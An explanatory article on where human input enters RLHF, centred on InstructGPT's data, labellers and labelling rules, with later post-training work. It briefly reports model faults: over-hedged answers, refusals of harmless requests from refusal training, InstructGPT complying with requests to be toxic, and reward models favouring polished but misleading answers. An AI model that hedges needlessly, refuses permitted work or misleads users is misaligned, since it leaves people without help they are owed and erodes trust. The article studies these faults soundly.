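# Where humans enter reinforcement learning from human feedback

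## The steps of RLHF and the people in each

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It starts with a model that already produces fluent text and turns it into one that does what a user asks. People write example answers and compare answers the model produces. Researchers then train a second model to predict those comparisons by scoring each answer, and use the scores to guide the last stage of training.

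Researchers first developed RLHF for simulated robots and Atari games, where people chose between clips of a program's behaviour. From 2019, several groups applied it to language models, testing it mainly on summarising. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to almost any request a person might type. OpenAI named the resulting models InstructGPT and later trained ChatGPT by the same methods, with small changes to the data collection.

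By 2026, RLHF was one part of post-training, which covers everything developers do to a model after its first long training run on web text (Lambert, 2026, *RLHF Book*). Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, divides post-training into three parts: imitation of examples, which teaches form; preference tuning, which teaches taste; and rewards that a program can check, which teach judgement. Some developers skip preference tuning, including those of the coding model in *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), because a program could check the answer to every prompt they trained on. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) adds rewards based on lists of written criteria.

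InstructGPT is still the most useful case because OpenAI published who wrote what, how much they wrote, and under which rules. Companies now disclose far less. In February 2026, Anthropic listed RLHF among the techniques used to train Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, from June, still mentions paid workers who select preferred answers, but names no training method. For the Claude models of that autumn, Anthropic (2026) mentions only "substantial post-training" on its transparency pages.

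### From continuing text to following an instruction

A pretrained language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. During pretraining, a program runs the model over an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To produce text, the computer draws a token from these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and repeats.

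Nothing in this procedure marks a request as something to carry out. Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave an example to Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*. If someone asks GPT-3, the pretrained model behind InstructGPT, to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might well respond with similar requests, such as to explain climate change or the big bang to a six-year-old. This response is useless as an answer, but it is quite a good guess at how a web page would continue, since the original request could easily appear in a list of exercises.

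Making a model larger does not fix this problem by itself. Lambert gave the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 405B, a much later model from Meta with 405 billion parameters. It named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and a search query about plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

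Users of GPT-3 could put a few worked examples in front of the question, so that a proper answer became the most likely continuation. This "few-shot" prompting closed part of the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT. In comparisons run by Ouyang and colleagues, people preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to plain GPT-3's in 85% of cases, and to those of GPT-3 with worked examples in 71%.

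GPT-3 improves with a few examples, which suggests that it already had much of the ability. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the training as a way to "unlock" what GPT-3 could already do, and reports that it used less than 2% of the computing power and data of pretraining. Lambert finds this view persuasive for light post-training but doubts that it holds for the newest models, whose developers use far more computing power for post-training.

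### Policy, reward and fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model, usually on a much smaller and more carefully chosen dataset. RLHF fine-tunes the model twice, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning.

A policy is a rule that gives a probability for each possible action in each situation. A language model is already a policy. The situation is the prompt x, the text the model receives, and the action is the whole answer y. The probability of the answer, written π(y | x), is the product of the probabilities the model gives to each token of the answer in turn.

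A reward is a number that measures how good an action was, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise the average reward. In the textbook setting, the reward comes from a fixed rule. In Lambert's example, a thermostat gets a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise, and it learns a sensible policy for switching the heater on and off by trial and error. Nobody can write such a rule for a good explanation of the moon landing, so RLHF gets its reward r(x, y) from a model of what people prefer.

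Another difference is that the thermostat acts repeatedly as the room changes. In standard RLHF, each episode ends after the policy receives one prompt, produces one answer and gets one number for the whole answer.

### The three steps

The first step is supervised fine-tuning. Labellers, people paid to write example answers or judge the model's answers, write a good response, called a demonstration, to each prompt they are given. The researchers then train GPT-3 to reproduce the demonstrations, using the same next-token objective as in pretraining. This step alone is enough to produce a model that answers a question where GPT-3 might have added more questions.

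A demonstration shows the model one acceptable answer, token by token, but doesn't show which answers to avoid or how much worse a different answer would have been. Comparisons between whole answers provide that information.

In the second step, labellers rank answers instead of writing them. For each prompt, the researchers sampled between four and nine answers from their models, and a labeller ordered them from best to worst. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. Each pair that the labeller didn't declare a tie yields a preference label, a record that this labeller judged one answer better than the other.

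The researchers train the reward model on these labels. They start with a language model and replace its last layer, which produces token probabilities, with one that produces a single number. Training then adjusts the model so that the answer the labeller preferred tends to get the higher number. This training uses only the differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the labellers' own demonstrations scored 0 on average. They used the same reward model, which had 6 billion parameters, to train policies of every size, up to 175 billion parameters.

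The third step is reinforcement learning. The training program draws a prompt at random, the policy produces an answer, and the reward model scores it. An algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) then changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The policy starts as a version of GPT-3 that has already been through supervised fine-tuning. Throughout training, the program compares the policy with a fixed copy of that starting model, called the reference model, and subtracts more from the reward the further the policy's probabilities move from those of the reference model.

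InstructGPT's policies each went through about 256,000 of these episodes on some 31,000 different prompts, so that each prompt came up roughly eight times.

Developers can repeat the second and third steps. Labellers compare answers from the newest policy, and the developers train a new reward model on the old and new labels together, then use it to train the policy again. Ouyang and colleagues did this to a small extent. Most of the answers their labellers ranked came from models trained only by imitation, and some came from policies trained with reinforcement learning.

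The three training sets differ in who wrote the prompts and in what people added to them.

| Step | Prompts from labellers | Prompts from customers | Total | What labellers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 | A demonstration for each prompt |
| 2. Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 | A ranking of four to nine answers for each prompt |
| 3. Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 | Nothing |

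The customers are people who tried early InstructGPT models in the Playground, an OpenAI web page where they could type prompts directly. Labellers wrote 89% of the prompts in the first set, 20% in the second and none in the third. This is largely because customers seldom gave GPT-3 plain instructions, which it handled badly, so labellers had to write the first ones. Once OpenAI had an early model that accepted instructions, customers supplied most of the later prompts.

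The 11,295 labeller prompts came from a smaller number of written instructions. Labellers often wrote one instruction with several worked examples, and the researchers built multiple training items from it by choosing different examples each time. The 33,207 prompts in the second row understate the data, since every ranking breaks up into many pairs. At 6 to 36 pairs per prompt, the reward model had roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons to train on, less the ties. The three totals can't be added to count different prompts because, as Lambert notes, the InstructGPT paper does not specify whether the third set reuses prompts from the other two.

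### Who contributes what

The phrase "human feedback" brings labellers to mind. They are one of several groups whose choices shape the result, and each group works with incomplete information.

| Who | What they produce | Which model it trains | What they never see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | The labelling rules (the written guidance on what makes an answer better), the hiring test, replies to labellers' questions, the settings of each training run | All of them, mostly through other people's work | How the answers fare inside customers' finished products |
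| Labellers, about 40 contractors | Prompts, demonstrations and rankings | The supervised model, from demonstrations; the reward model, from rankings | Where a customer will use an answer; the answers as they earn reward in step three |
| Customers | Prompts | All of them; in step three, theirs are the only prompts | The demonstrations and rankings that labellers attach to their prompts |
| Evaluators, some of them the same labellers and some newly hired | Comparisons and ratings of the trained models' answers | None | Where a customer would use the answer |

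The difference between customer and labeller matters most for the data, because the labeller has only the text of the prompt and must work out what the customer wanted. The researchers asked labellers to do their best at this and to skip a prompt when the task was very unclear. A preference label therefore includes a guess about someone else's intention. Ouyang and colleagues concede that the labeller's reading can differ from what the customer intended, and the customer has no opportunity to correct it during the procedure.

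The researchers also lacked context. Early in the project they had labellers mark answers as potentially harmful, but they stopped because this required too much speculation about where the text would be used. An abusive paragraph is harmful in a customer service chat but may be useful to someone building an abuse filter. The team used prompts from the Playground and no data from customers' live products, so they could not tell which case applied. Labellers instead recorded narrower things, such as whether an answer contained violent content or was inappropriate for a customer assistant.

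Many customers were building products for users of their own, who can want different things from the model. For example, a company may want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible, even if those people don't want that. The table has no row for these end users, or for people who never use the model but are affected by its text. Their interests are considered only to the extent that a customer's prompt, a labeller's judgement or a researcher's rule takes account of them.

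The researchers produced very little of the training data but influenced all of it by deciding what the labellers should value and settling doubtful cases in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues state that the procedure fits the model to their own preferences as well as the labellers', and they do not claim that either group is the right source of preferences.

All this human work comes before or after the last training step. During that step the policy produced about 256,000 answers, and no person's rating of any of them went into the reward. The labellers' rankings affected the step only through the reward model, which had been trained on rankings of other answers, most of them from models that had not yet been through any reinforcement learning. The demonstrations affected it through the reference model, which keeps the policy close to what it learned by imitation. Customers had supplied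 the prompts, and the researchers had set the size of the penalty for departing from the reference model. If the reward model gave a high score to an answer that every labeller would have rejected, the training program still raised the probability of that answer. A labeller could object only later, by ranking answers for a new reward model or by giving the finished model a low rating in an evaluation.

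## Writing the prompts and the example answers

Labellers had to write InstructGPT's first prompts because OpenAI's customers were still writing text for GPT-3 to continue. In an example from Ouyang and colleagues, someone who wants names for a baby boy types a heading and the start of a list ("1. Alfred", "2. Theo", "3.") for the model to continue. OpenAI needed plain requests instead, such as "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career".

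### Three kinds of prompt

For plain prompts, labellers could make up any task, as long as the tasks varied. For few-shot prompts, a labeller wrote one instruction and several queries with their answers. The instruction might be "Give the sentiment for a tweet", with tweets as the queries and "Positive" or "Negative" as the answers. The researchers built K training examples from K query-answer pairs. Each example's prompt contained K − 1 solved pairs and the remaining query, which the model had to answer.

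User-based prompts came closest to real demand. People on the waiting list for OpenAI's models had described their intended uses in their applications. To protect the applicants' privacy, a separate labeller read a list of applications and wrote vague versions of the tasks, and other labellers then wrote prompts to match.

OpenAI trained the first InstructGPT model on this material by imitation alone and released it as a beta in early 2021. Customers then submitted their own prompts. The researchers took at most about 200 from each customer and dropped prompts that shared a long opening with another, to keep one user's near copies from filling the dataset.

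### What the choice of prompts decides

Training adjusts the model's answers to the prompts in the set, so whoever picks the prompts decides in which situations the labellers' judgement counts. In InstructGPT's reward-model data, 45.6% of customers' prompts asked for a piece of writing, 11.2% asked for ideas, and 3.5% asked the model to sort text into categories. About 96% of the whole dataset was in English. For most of the project, OpenAI picked the customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees, so the group was skewed towards people those employees knew and did not represent the public.

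InstructGPT could answer questions about code and follow instructions in French, even though both were rare in its training data. But it often replied in English to prompts in other languages.

Ouyang and colleagues also tested very different prompts, taken from FLAN and T0, two public collections of language-processing datasets. The datasets include reading-comprehension questions and movie reviews to classify, with each item reworded as an instruction. They fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 separately on each collection, using about a million examples from each. On prompts from OpenAI's customers, labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to the FLAN model's 78% of the time and to the T0 model's 79% of the time.

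Those two figures mix the effect of the prompts with that of reinforcement learning, which was used only on InstructGPT. A fairer test of the data is the comparison with the model that OpenAI fine-tuned only on its roughly 13,000 demonstrations. The FLAN model won 29.8% of those comparisons and the T0 model 26.8%, despite training on almost eighty times as many examples.

Ouyang and colleagues give two reasons. First, researchers build public datasets around tasks that a program can grade, such as classification and question answering. These made up only about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Second, the public datasets lack the variety of real users' requests. InstructGPT did have an advantage, since its training and test prompts came from the same source. The result therefore shows how much it matters that training prompts resemble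 the prompts a model will get, not that FLAN and T0 are poor data for every purpose. Ouyang and colleagues thought the most broadly capable model would combine both types of data.

*Olmo 3* (2025), on the Allen Institute for AI's open models, describes a series of small training runs that isolate the effect better. Each run used the same 100,000 examples plus up to 100,000 more of a single kind. When the developers added prompts with constraints that a program can check, the model's score on a test of such constraints rose from 35.7 to 70.4, but its score on one coding test fell from 35.4 to 25.0.

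### Demonstrations and the imitation loss

Supervised fine-tuning on the labellers' answers minimises a loss, a number that is large when the model gives the labeller's words a low probability. In the form given in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), with π for the model, x for the prompt and y for a demonstration of T tokens, it is

L = −(1/T) Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The sum runs over only the tokens of the answer. The prompt serves as context, and the model is not trained to produce it.

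Suppose the prompt is "Which planet is the largest?" and the labeller writes "Jupiter." The demonstration has three tokens: "Jupiter", the full stop and a marker that ends the answer.

| Token | Probability before training | −log | Probability after training | −log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jupiter | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| . | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| end marker | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
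| **Average (the loss)** | | **1.77** | | **0.13** |

The probability of the whole answer, which is the product of the three, rises from 0.5% to about 68%. Most of the initial loss comes from the end marker. A pretrained model may well predict the right planet, but it is unlikely to stop there, because a web page would go on to the next quiz question.

Example answers shape the model more directly than any other human contribution to RLHF. The model is trained to reproduce the labeller's exact words, including the punctuation, without a second model to predict what the labeller would have liked. If labellers open every answer by politely acknowledging the question, the model will do the same.

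### What a demonstration can't teach

The loss compares the model's output only with the labeller's answer. At each position, the model computes a raw score for every token it could produce and converts the scores into probabilities. Training raises the score of the labeller's token and lowers the score of each other token in proportion to its current probability. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.40 to "The", as the start of "The largest planet is Jupiter", and 0.10 to the wrong answer, "Saturn". If the labeller's answer starts with neither word, training lowers the score of "The" four times as much as the score of "Saturn", even though "The" begins a correct answer.

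This becomes a practical obstacle when the model is already capable. *Olmo 3* describes a model that had been trained on about two million examples. Training it further to imitate answers from Qwen3 32B, a strong model from the Chinese company Alibaba, made it worse. The developers then paired those same answers with bad ones from a much smaller Qwen3 model and trained their model to favour the better answer in each pair. The 7-billion-parameter version's average score on a set of reasoning, knowledge and coding tests rose from 70.1 to 72.7. The model could still learn from the good answers, but only by comparing them with worse ones.

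Cost is another limit. InstructGPT's labellers wrote about 620,000 tokens of answers, including those the researchers held back for checking. That was affordable because most answers were short. Half the answers to labeller-written prompts ran to 18 tokens or fewer. Long answers from specialists cost far more, and Yao, Yi and colleagues (2023) point out in *From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values* that for some tasks people struggle to produce a professional example at all.

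The quality of the example answers also depends on the writer's ability. Meta's paper *Llama 2* (2023) reports that even proficient writers differed a great deal, and that the chat model learned to reproduce the whole range, including the bad writing. Different suppliers of labellers also led to markedly different models. Meta's researchers argue that the best writers' skill caps what a model can learn by imitation, but that people can judge between two answers even when both are better than anything they could write. The researchers compared 180 human-written examples with answers from their fine-tuned model, found that the model's were often just as good, and moved more of the labelling effort to comparing answers.

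Standard fine-tuning gives every demonstration the same weight, regardless of how careful its writer was. *REALM* (2026) proposes recording who supplied each example so that training can account for differences in expertise.

### Why demonstrations matter after the first step

For InstructGPT, the researchers made the starting model for reinforcement learning by training on the demonstrations twice, with 10% ordinary pretraining text mixed in. A copy of this model serves as the reference model, so the labellers' words continue to influence training during reinforcement learning, because an answer that is very improbable under the reference model needs a higher reward to be worth producing.

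Reinforcement learning also depends on what the policy already does, because it can only reward answers that the policy produces. In *Rufus-Air*, a full account of post-training at Amazon, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe imitation as setting the floor for the later stages. For example, if a model doesn't lay out its answers in a format that a grading program can read, the later training has to go into fixing the format. Their model scored 90.8 on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, after imitation alone, and 88.3 after seven more stages of training.

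Imitation loss on demonstrations the model hasn't seen is a poor guide for choosing the starting model, because a model can match one labeller's exact words less well while giving answers that people like more. InstructGPT's loss on such demonstrations began to rise after one pass through the data, but people's ratings of its answers kept improving with more passes. The researchers used 16 passes for the models they trained only by imitation.

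Test scores at this stage can mislead too. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025), models that saw varied examples without repetition did about 5% worse on reasoning tests than models that saw fewer examples many times, but 5.94% better after reinforcement learning.

### Few examples or many

In 2023 the evidence seemed to favour small, carefully built sets of examples. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, picking popular answers and filtering for the style of a helpful assistant. They wrote 200 themselves and adapted the last 50 from a public collection of tasks. Across 300 test prompts, people judged the model's answer at least as good as DaVinci003's, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65% of cases,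 and at least as good as GPT-4's in 43%.

Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it which style to use. In tests on a smaller model, filtering the answers for quality raised the average grade by half a point on a six-point scale, but adding more examples of the same kind raised it little or not at all.

The 43% includes ties, so people still preferred GPT-4's answer more than half the time. LIMA's answers average nearly 700 tokens, so its thousand examples contain somewhat more answer text than all of InstructGPT's demonstrations. Meta's researchers reached a similar view on *Llama 2*. They set aside millions of examples from other sources and stopped collecting their own at 27,540.

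*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* still teaches LIMA's result as a principle, but developers now use far more examples. The larger *Olmo 3* reasoning models learned from about 2.25 million examples and *Rufus-Air* from 9.01 million. The numbers have grown because people no longer write the answers and because developers use imitation to teach more than style. In *Rufus-Air*, mathematics and multi-step coding make up 19% of the examples but 49% of the text the model learns to produce, because each answer includes long reasoning.

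### Written by people or by models

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) showed in *Self-Instruct* how little human writing the first step could require. They and their labmates wrote 175 tasks, each with one example. A program repeatedly gave GPT-3 eight instructions from the growing pool, six written by people and two by the model, and had it continue the list. GPT-3 then wrote inputs and answers for the new tasks, and the program discarded instructions that were too similar to existing ones. This produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them.

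One of the researchers checked 200 of the examples and found that only 58% had a correct and acceptable answer. The fine-tuned model still scored 39.9 on a benchmark of unfamiliar tasks, compared with 6.8 for plain GPT-3 and 40.8 for an early InstructGPT model trained on human demonstrations. The many wrong answers did little harm, which supports the idea that this kind of training taught GPT-3 the form of an answer rather than the facts in it.

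*Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used human-written web pages as the answers and had a model write a prompt that each page could plausibly answer.

Recent open projects generally use some human-written prompts but almost no human-written answers. *Olmo 3* drew chat prompts from WildChat, a collection of real user conversations with ChatGPT, and from OpenAssistant, for which volunteers wrote both sides of a conversation. The developers kept the volunteers' prompts but had DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, write new answers. QwQ-32B, a model from Alibaba, answered many of the mathematics and coding prompts.

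For *Rufus-Air*, Chang and colleagues combined 17 public datasets and commissioned no new human writing. Many of the datasets include answers written by models such as DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. *K2-Horizon* (November 2026) relied mainly on two newer Chinese models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, to write both the tasks and the worked solutions.

People still influence such data indirectly, by choosing the source model, the prompts and the filters. The filters matter because a model trained by imitation copies whatever is in the text. The *Olmo 3* team removed answers that mentioned other AI developers, and reasoning that reflected Chinese political values. Wording also has an effect. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), researchers trained a model to show traits such as concern for animal welfare, using two versions of the same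 examples, one reworded by the model itself and one worded by a different model. The model's own wording did less damage to its score on a science test, but the other model's wording instilled the trait more strongly.

### When the prompts leave something out

InstructGPT sometimes accepted a false premise in a prompt. When a prompt asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model answered that there were many theories and cited unnamed experts who believe that eating a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. Ouyang and colleagues chose this prompt to illustrate the weakness, so it doesn't show how common the mistake was. They suspected that too few prompts in the training set contained false premises, and that the model didn't generalise well from those few.

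The explanation is plausible, though they didn't test it by adding such prompts and retraining. Plain GPT-3 also accepted the premise about the socks, and its answer was about tasting enlightenment. The habit of continuing from whatever a text assumes comes from pretraining, and labellers can correct it in a demonstration only if they are given a prompt with a false premise. OpenAI's labelling rules for the final evaluation did cover false premises. For example, a good answer to a question about why Hillary Clinton went to jail had to reject the premise. But those rules were for grading the finished model and couldn't make up for examples missing from its training.

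Later work fits the suspected cause. *Judge Before Answer* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) found that models which take both images and text still struggled with false premises, but improved significantly after training aimed at false premises. *MultiHoax* (2025) reported that newer language models handled simple cases easily, so researchers needed subtler questions to make them fail.

Some models still have this weakness. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) reports that a small model that runs on users' own devices made up answers to 69.1% of 110 false-premise questions, compared with about 26% for a comparable Gemma model and 13% for a Llama model. The on-device model wrongly declined only 0.7% of 150 ordinary questions, so it wasn't simply answering too freely or too cautiously overall.

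Adding more false-premise prompts is only a partial remedy, because a model has to know the facts to tell a false premise from a true one. *Don't ‘Well, Actually’ Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that models that check premises badly get worse at answering questions in general. A developer who adds false-premise questions also needs to include strange-sounding questions whose premises are true.

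## Writing the labelling rules and choosing the labellers

Ouyang and colleagues shaped the rankings of InstructGPT's answers by choosing the labellers, writing down what counted as a better answer, and settling hard cases in the shared chat room.

### Screening the candidates

OpenAI found its candidates through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. The researchers gave them four tests:

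1. Candidates flagged sensitive prompts and answers, meaning any that could stir strong negative feelings. The researchers measured how often the flags matched their own.
2. Candidates ranked several answers to a customer's prompt by overall quality, and the researchers compared the rankings with theirs.
3. Candidates wrote demonstrations for a few sensitive prompts that needed a careful reply. The researchers marked each one from 1 to 7.
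4. Candidates said for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech.

The researchers looked for at least 75% agreement on the flags and the rankings, and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the demonstrations. These were soft limits, and the researchers used their judgement to make the final choice. The 75% threshold was demanding, since researchers in earlier work on summaries had agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

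The researchers wanted a team that was sensitive to the preferences of different groups, but OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so they used the fourth test as a substitute. However, the other three tests rewarded candidates for agreeing with the researchers. A candidate who noticed an insult that the researchers had missed would lose marks, even if the people insulted would have agreed with the candidate.

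About half the team answered a voluntary survey about themselves. Of these 19 people, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three-quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a degree.

The screening had little visible effect on the main result. Labellers from the same suppliers who took no screening test preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the screened labellers did. However, that comparison covers ordinary customer prompts, while the screening tests concentrated on sensitive ones.

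The choice of labellers can matter a great deal on sensitive questions. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the labellers whose answers were most inconsistent and recounted the votes on harm. The majority verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts. A developer who decides which labellers to drop therefore also partly decides what counts as harmful, though the recount doesn't establish which verdict was right.

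Few developers publish as much about their labellers as OpenAI did in 2022. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what companies disclose, notes that Meta described the tests for people who wrote Llama 2's example answers. Meta did not say whether the people who compared answers took the same tests, how many labellers there were or who they were.

### What the rules asked for

OpenAI revised its labelling rules throughout the project. The published excerpt comes from the final evaluation, in which labellers had to check that answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. Being helpful includes "Answering the question they meant to ask, even if they mis-asked it". A truthful answer contains accurate information and "doesn't mislead the user". Being harmless includes "Not giving bad real-world advice, or promoting illegal activity".

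When these aims conflict, the rules rank truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness for most tasks. A labeller should choose the more helpful answer only if it is much more helpful, is only slightly less truthful or harmless, and does not concern a high-stakes subject such as medicine, law or loan applications.

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. Answer A gives six clear steps that work, but wrongly adds that the stain becomes permanent after an hour. Answer B is completely accurate but says only that fresh stains are easier to remove. Labellers would normally rank B higher because it is more truthful. Here they should rank A higher, because it is much more helpful, its mistake is small, and the stakes are low. If the question were about taking two medicines together, and A were equally thorough with one small mistake, they should rank B higher because the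 stakes would be high.

To apply the rule, the labeller still has to decide what counts as "much more" and "slightly less". For borderline cases, the suggested test is which answer the labeller would rather get from a customer assistant.

### Helpfulness first in training

OpenAI told labellers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing the training data, but to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

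Ouyang and colleagues say the order of priorities in the evaluation reflects what they really cared about. Using it in training would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests, which they left for later work. A refusal that suits one customer's product may be wrong for another's, and a model trained to refuse may turn down harmless requests.

Both orders give the same ranking when one answer is better in every respect. They give opposite rankings when, for example, a user asks for something harmful and one answer supplies it while the other declines. A labeller working on the training data would favour the answer that complied, and an evaluator would usually favour the one that declined.

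As one would expect from the training labels, InstructGPT usually did what the user asked, even when that could cause harm. When told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. The order of priorities may not be the only cause, because any model that gets better at following instructions also gets better at following bad ones.

### Rewarding humility and getting hedging

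OpenAI also told labellers to reward epistemic humility (admitting what one doesn't know). Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT's answers were too hedged. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, the model produced an answer stating that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately. The answer listed factors such as the cannonball's size, weight and density before mentioning that the pumpkin might be obliterated.

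The suspected mechanism is that labellers who had been told to value humility tended to prefer answers that hedged, and the reward model learned to score those answers higher. A ranking does not include the labeller's reasons, so the reward model had no direct way to distinguish a sensible admission of uncertainty from a list of excuses.

The researchers did not test this explanation by changing the rule and retraining. They picked the pumpkin prompt to illustrate the fault, and plain GPT-3 did worse on it, claiming that a pumpkin is a strong magnet. The explanation is still a useful warning for anyone writing labelling rules, because a rule that is sensible for difficult questions can reward the wrong answer to an easy one.

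### Broad criteria or one rule at a time

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic mostly let labellers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Labellers chatted with a model and, at each turn, chose the more helpful and honest of two answers. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful answer. Labellers never had to weigh helpfulness against harm in a single choice. The researchers did that later, when they combined the two sets of data.

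The researchers also chose labellers differently. Most of the data came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. About 20 workers had produced roughly 80% of the early data, and the researchers kept those whose conversations were varied and sophisticated. They guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well, and writing was easier to check than judgement.

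When the researchers later compared labels, the workers agreed with them only about 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The labels were still useful. A reward model trained on them picked the better answer in 86% of a separate set of comparisons that Anthropic designed to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Its most confident mistakes were about honesty, where it scored polished but misleading answers higher than ones that admitted ignorance.

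The labelling may help explain those mistakes. The researchers had told workers that "lying isn't helpful", but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. Workers often preferred answers with broken web links, which they could have discovered by clicking. Telling labellers to value honesty has a limited effect if they don't check what they read.

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) broke good behaviour down into 23 short rules for Sparrow, a chatbot from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. One rule was "Do not make statements which are threatening". A labeller received a single rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it, and then judged whether it had. Labellers first went through an interactive tutorial, and the researchers checked that they understood the task. In a separate task, labellers chose the best of several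 answers.

Glaese and colleagues tested whether the specific rules were useful. In 538 conversations, labellers tried to make the chatbot break one specific rule. In another 540, they tried to make it break a general rule against harmful statements, with the specific harm rules listed as examples. Other labellers then rated every conversation against all the rules, with two people judging each rule.

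Labellers agreed more on whether the chatbot had broken any specific rule (0.53) than on whether it had broken the general one (0.37), on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The specific rules also produced a better automatic detector. A model trained to check one rule at a time scored 0.85 at telling bad conversations from good ones, compared with 0.77 for a model trained only to detect whether anything was wrong, where guessing scores 0.5. With half the training data, the scores were 0.81 and 0.69.

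Specific rules also helped labellers find problems they would otherwise have overlooked. People looking for harm in general seldom tried to get the chatbot to give financial advice, even though the rule against it was on their list.

No list of rules is complete. At least 19 of the conversations about harm in general contained problems that none of the specific rules covered. Rules about single answers also can't catch patterns across many answers. For example, Sparrow could obey its rule against stereotypes in every reply and still rarely mention women when people asked about notable scientists.

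Even the people who write the rules can struggle to apply them. In one exchange that Glaese and colleagues published, a researcher misread a Sparrow conversation, a second corrected the mistake, and a third then pointed out a flaw that both had missed.

### Three reasons to follow a label

OpenAI screened labellers for agreement with its researchers, while Anthropic chose not to. Which approach is better depends on why a developer should care what labellers think. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possible reasons.

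He calls the first one "extension". Designers can't judge every answer, so labellers judge as the designers would. If the designers disagree with a label, they can overrule it.

Labels can also be evidence of something the designers don't know, either a fact, such as the correct dose of a drug, or a community's opinion, such as whether people find a word offensive. Designers lose this evidence if they ignore the labels.

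Finally, labellers can have authority. Coyne compares them to a small legislature that represents the public. Designers then have a reason to follow the group's decision even if they think it is mistaken, just as people have a reason to accept a vote they lost. Coyne argues that labellers have this authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the population, and probably only if the company agrees to be bound by their decisions.

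Each role calls for a different way of collecting labels.

| Role of the labeller | Whom to choose | How to word the question | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension of the designers | People who judge as the designers would | "Which best fits company policy?" | Against the designers' own labels, or by agreement between labellers | A majority verdict is usually enough |
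| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Is this true, given what you know? | By agreement between labellers | A majority verdict is usually enough |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would the community find this offensive? | Not by agreement, because people really do differ | Keep the proportion on each side |
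| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Not by agreement, because the group is setting the standard | Whatever is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

Mixing these roles can defeat the purpose of the labels. If a company wants to know what the public finds offensive but removes labellers who disagree with its staff, it mostly learns what its staff find offensive. A company can't combine authority and extension, because selecting labellers for agreement removes the independence that authority requires. Evidence and authority are easier to combine. People accept a jury's verdict partly because juries tend to get the facts right and partly because the jurors were chosen at random.

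Vague rules can also lead labellers to judge answers differently. OpenAI asked them whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless without saying by whose standards. One labeller might apply company policy, another their own values and another their guess at public opinion. The reward model would then learn a mix of these standards that nobody had chosen.

Coyne also warns that a company might say it deferred to experts or to representatives of the public while keeping most of the control. It would then appear to share the responsibility for harmful answers when it was still largely to blame.

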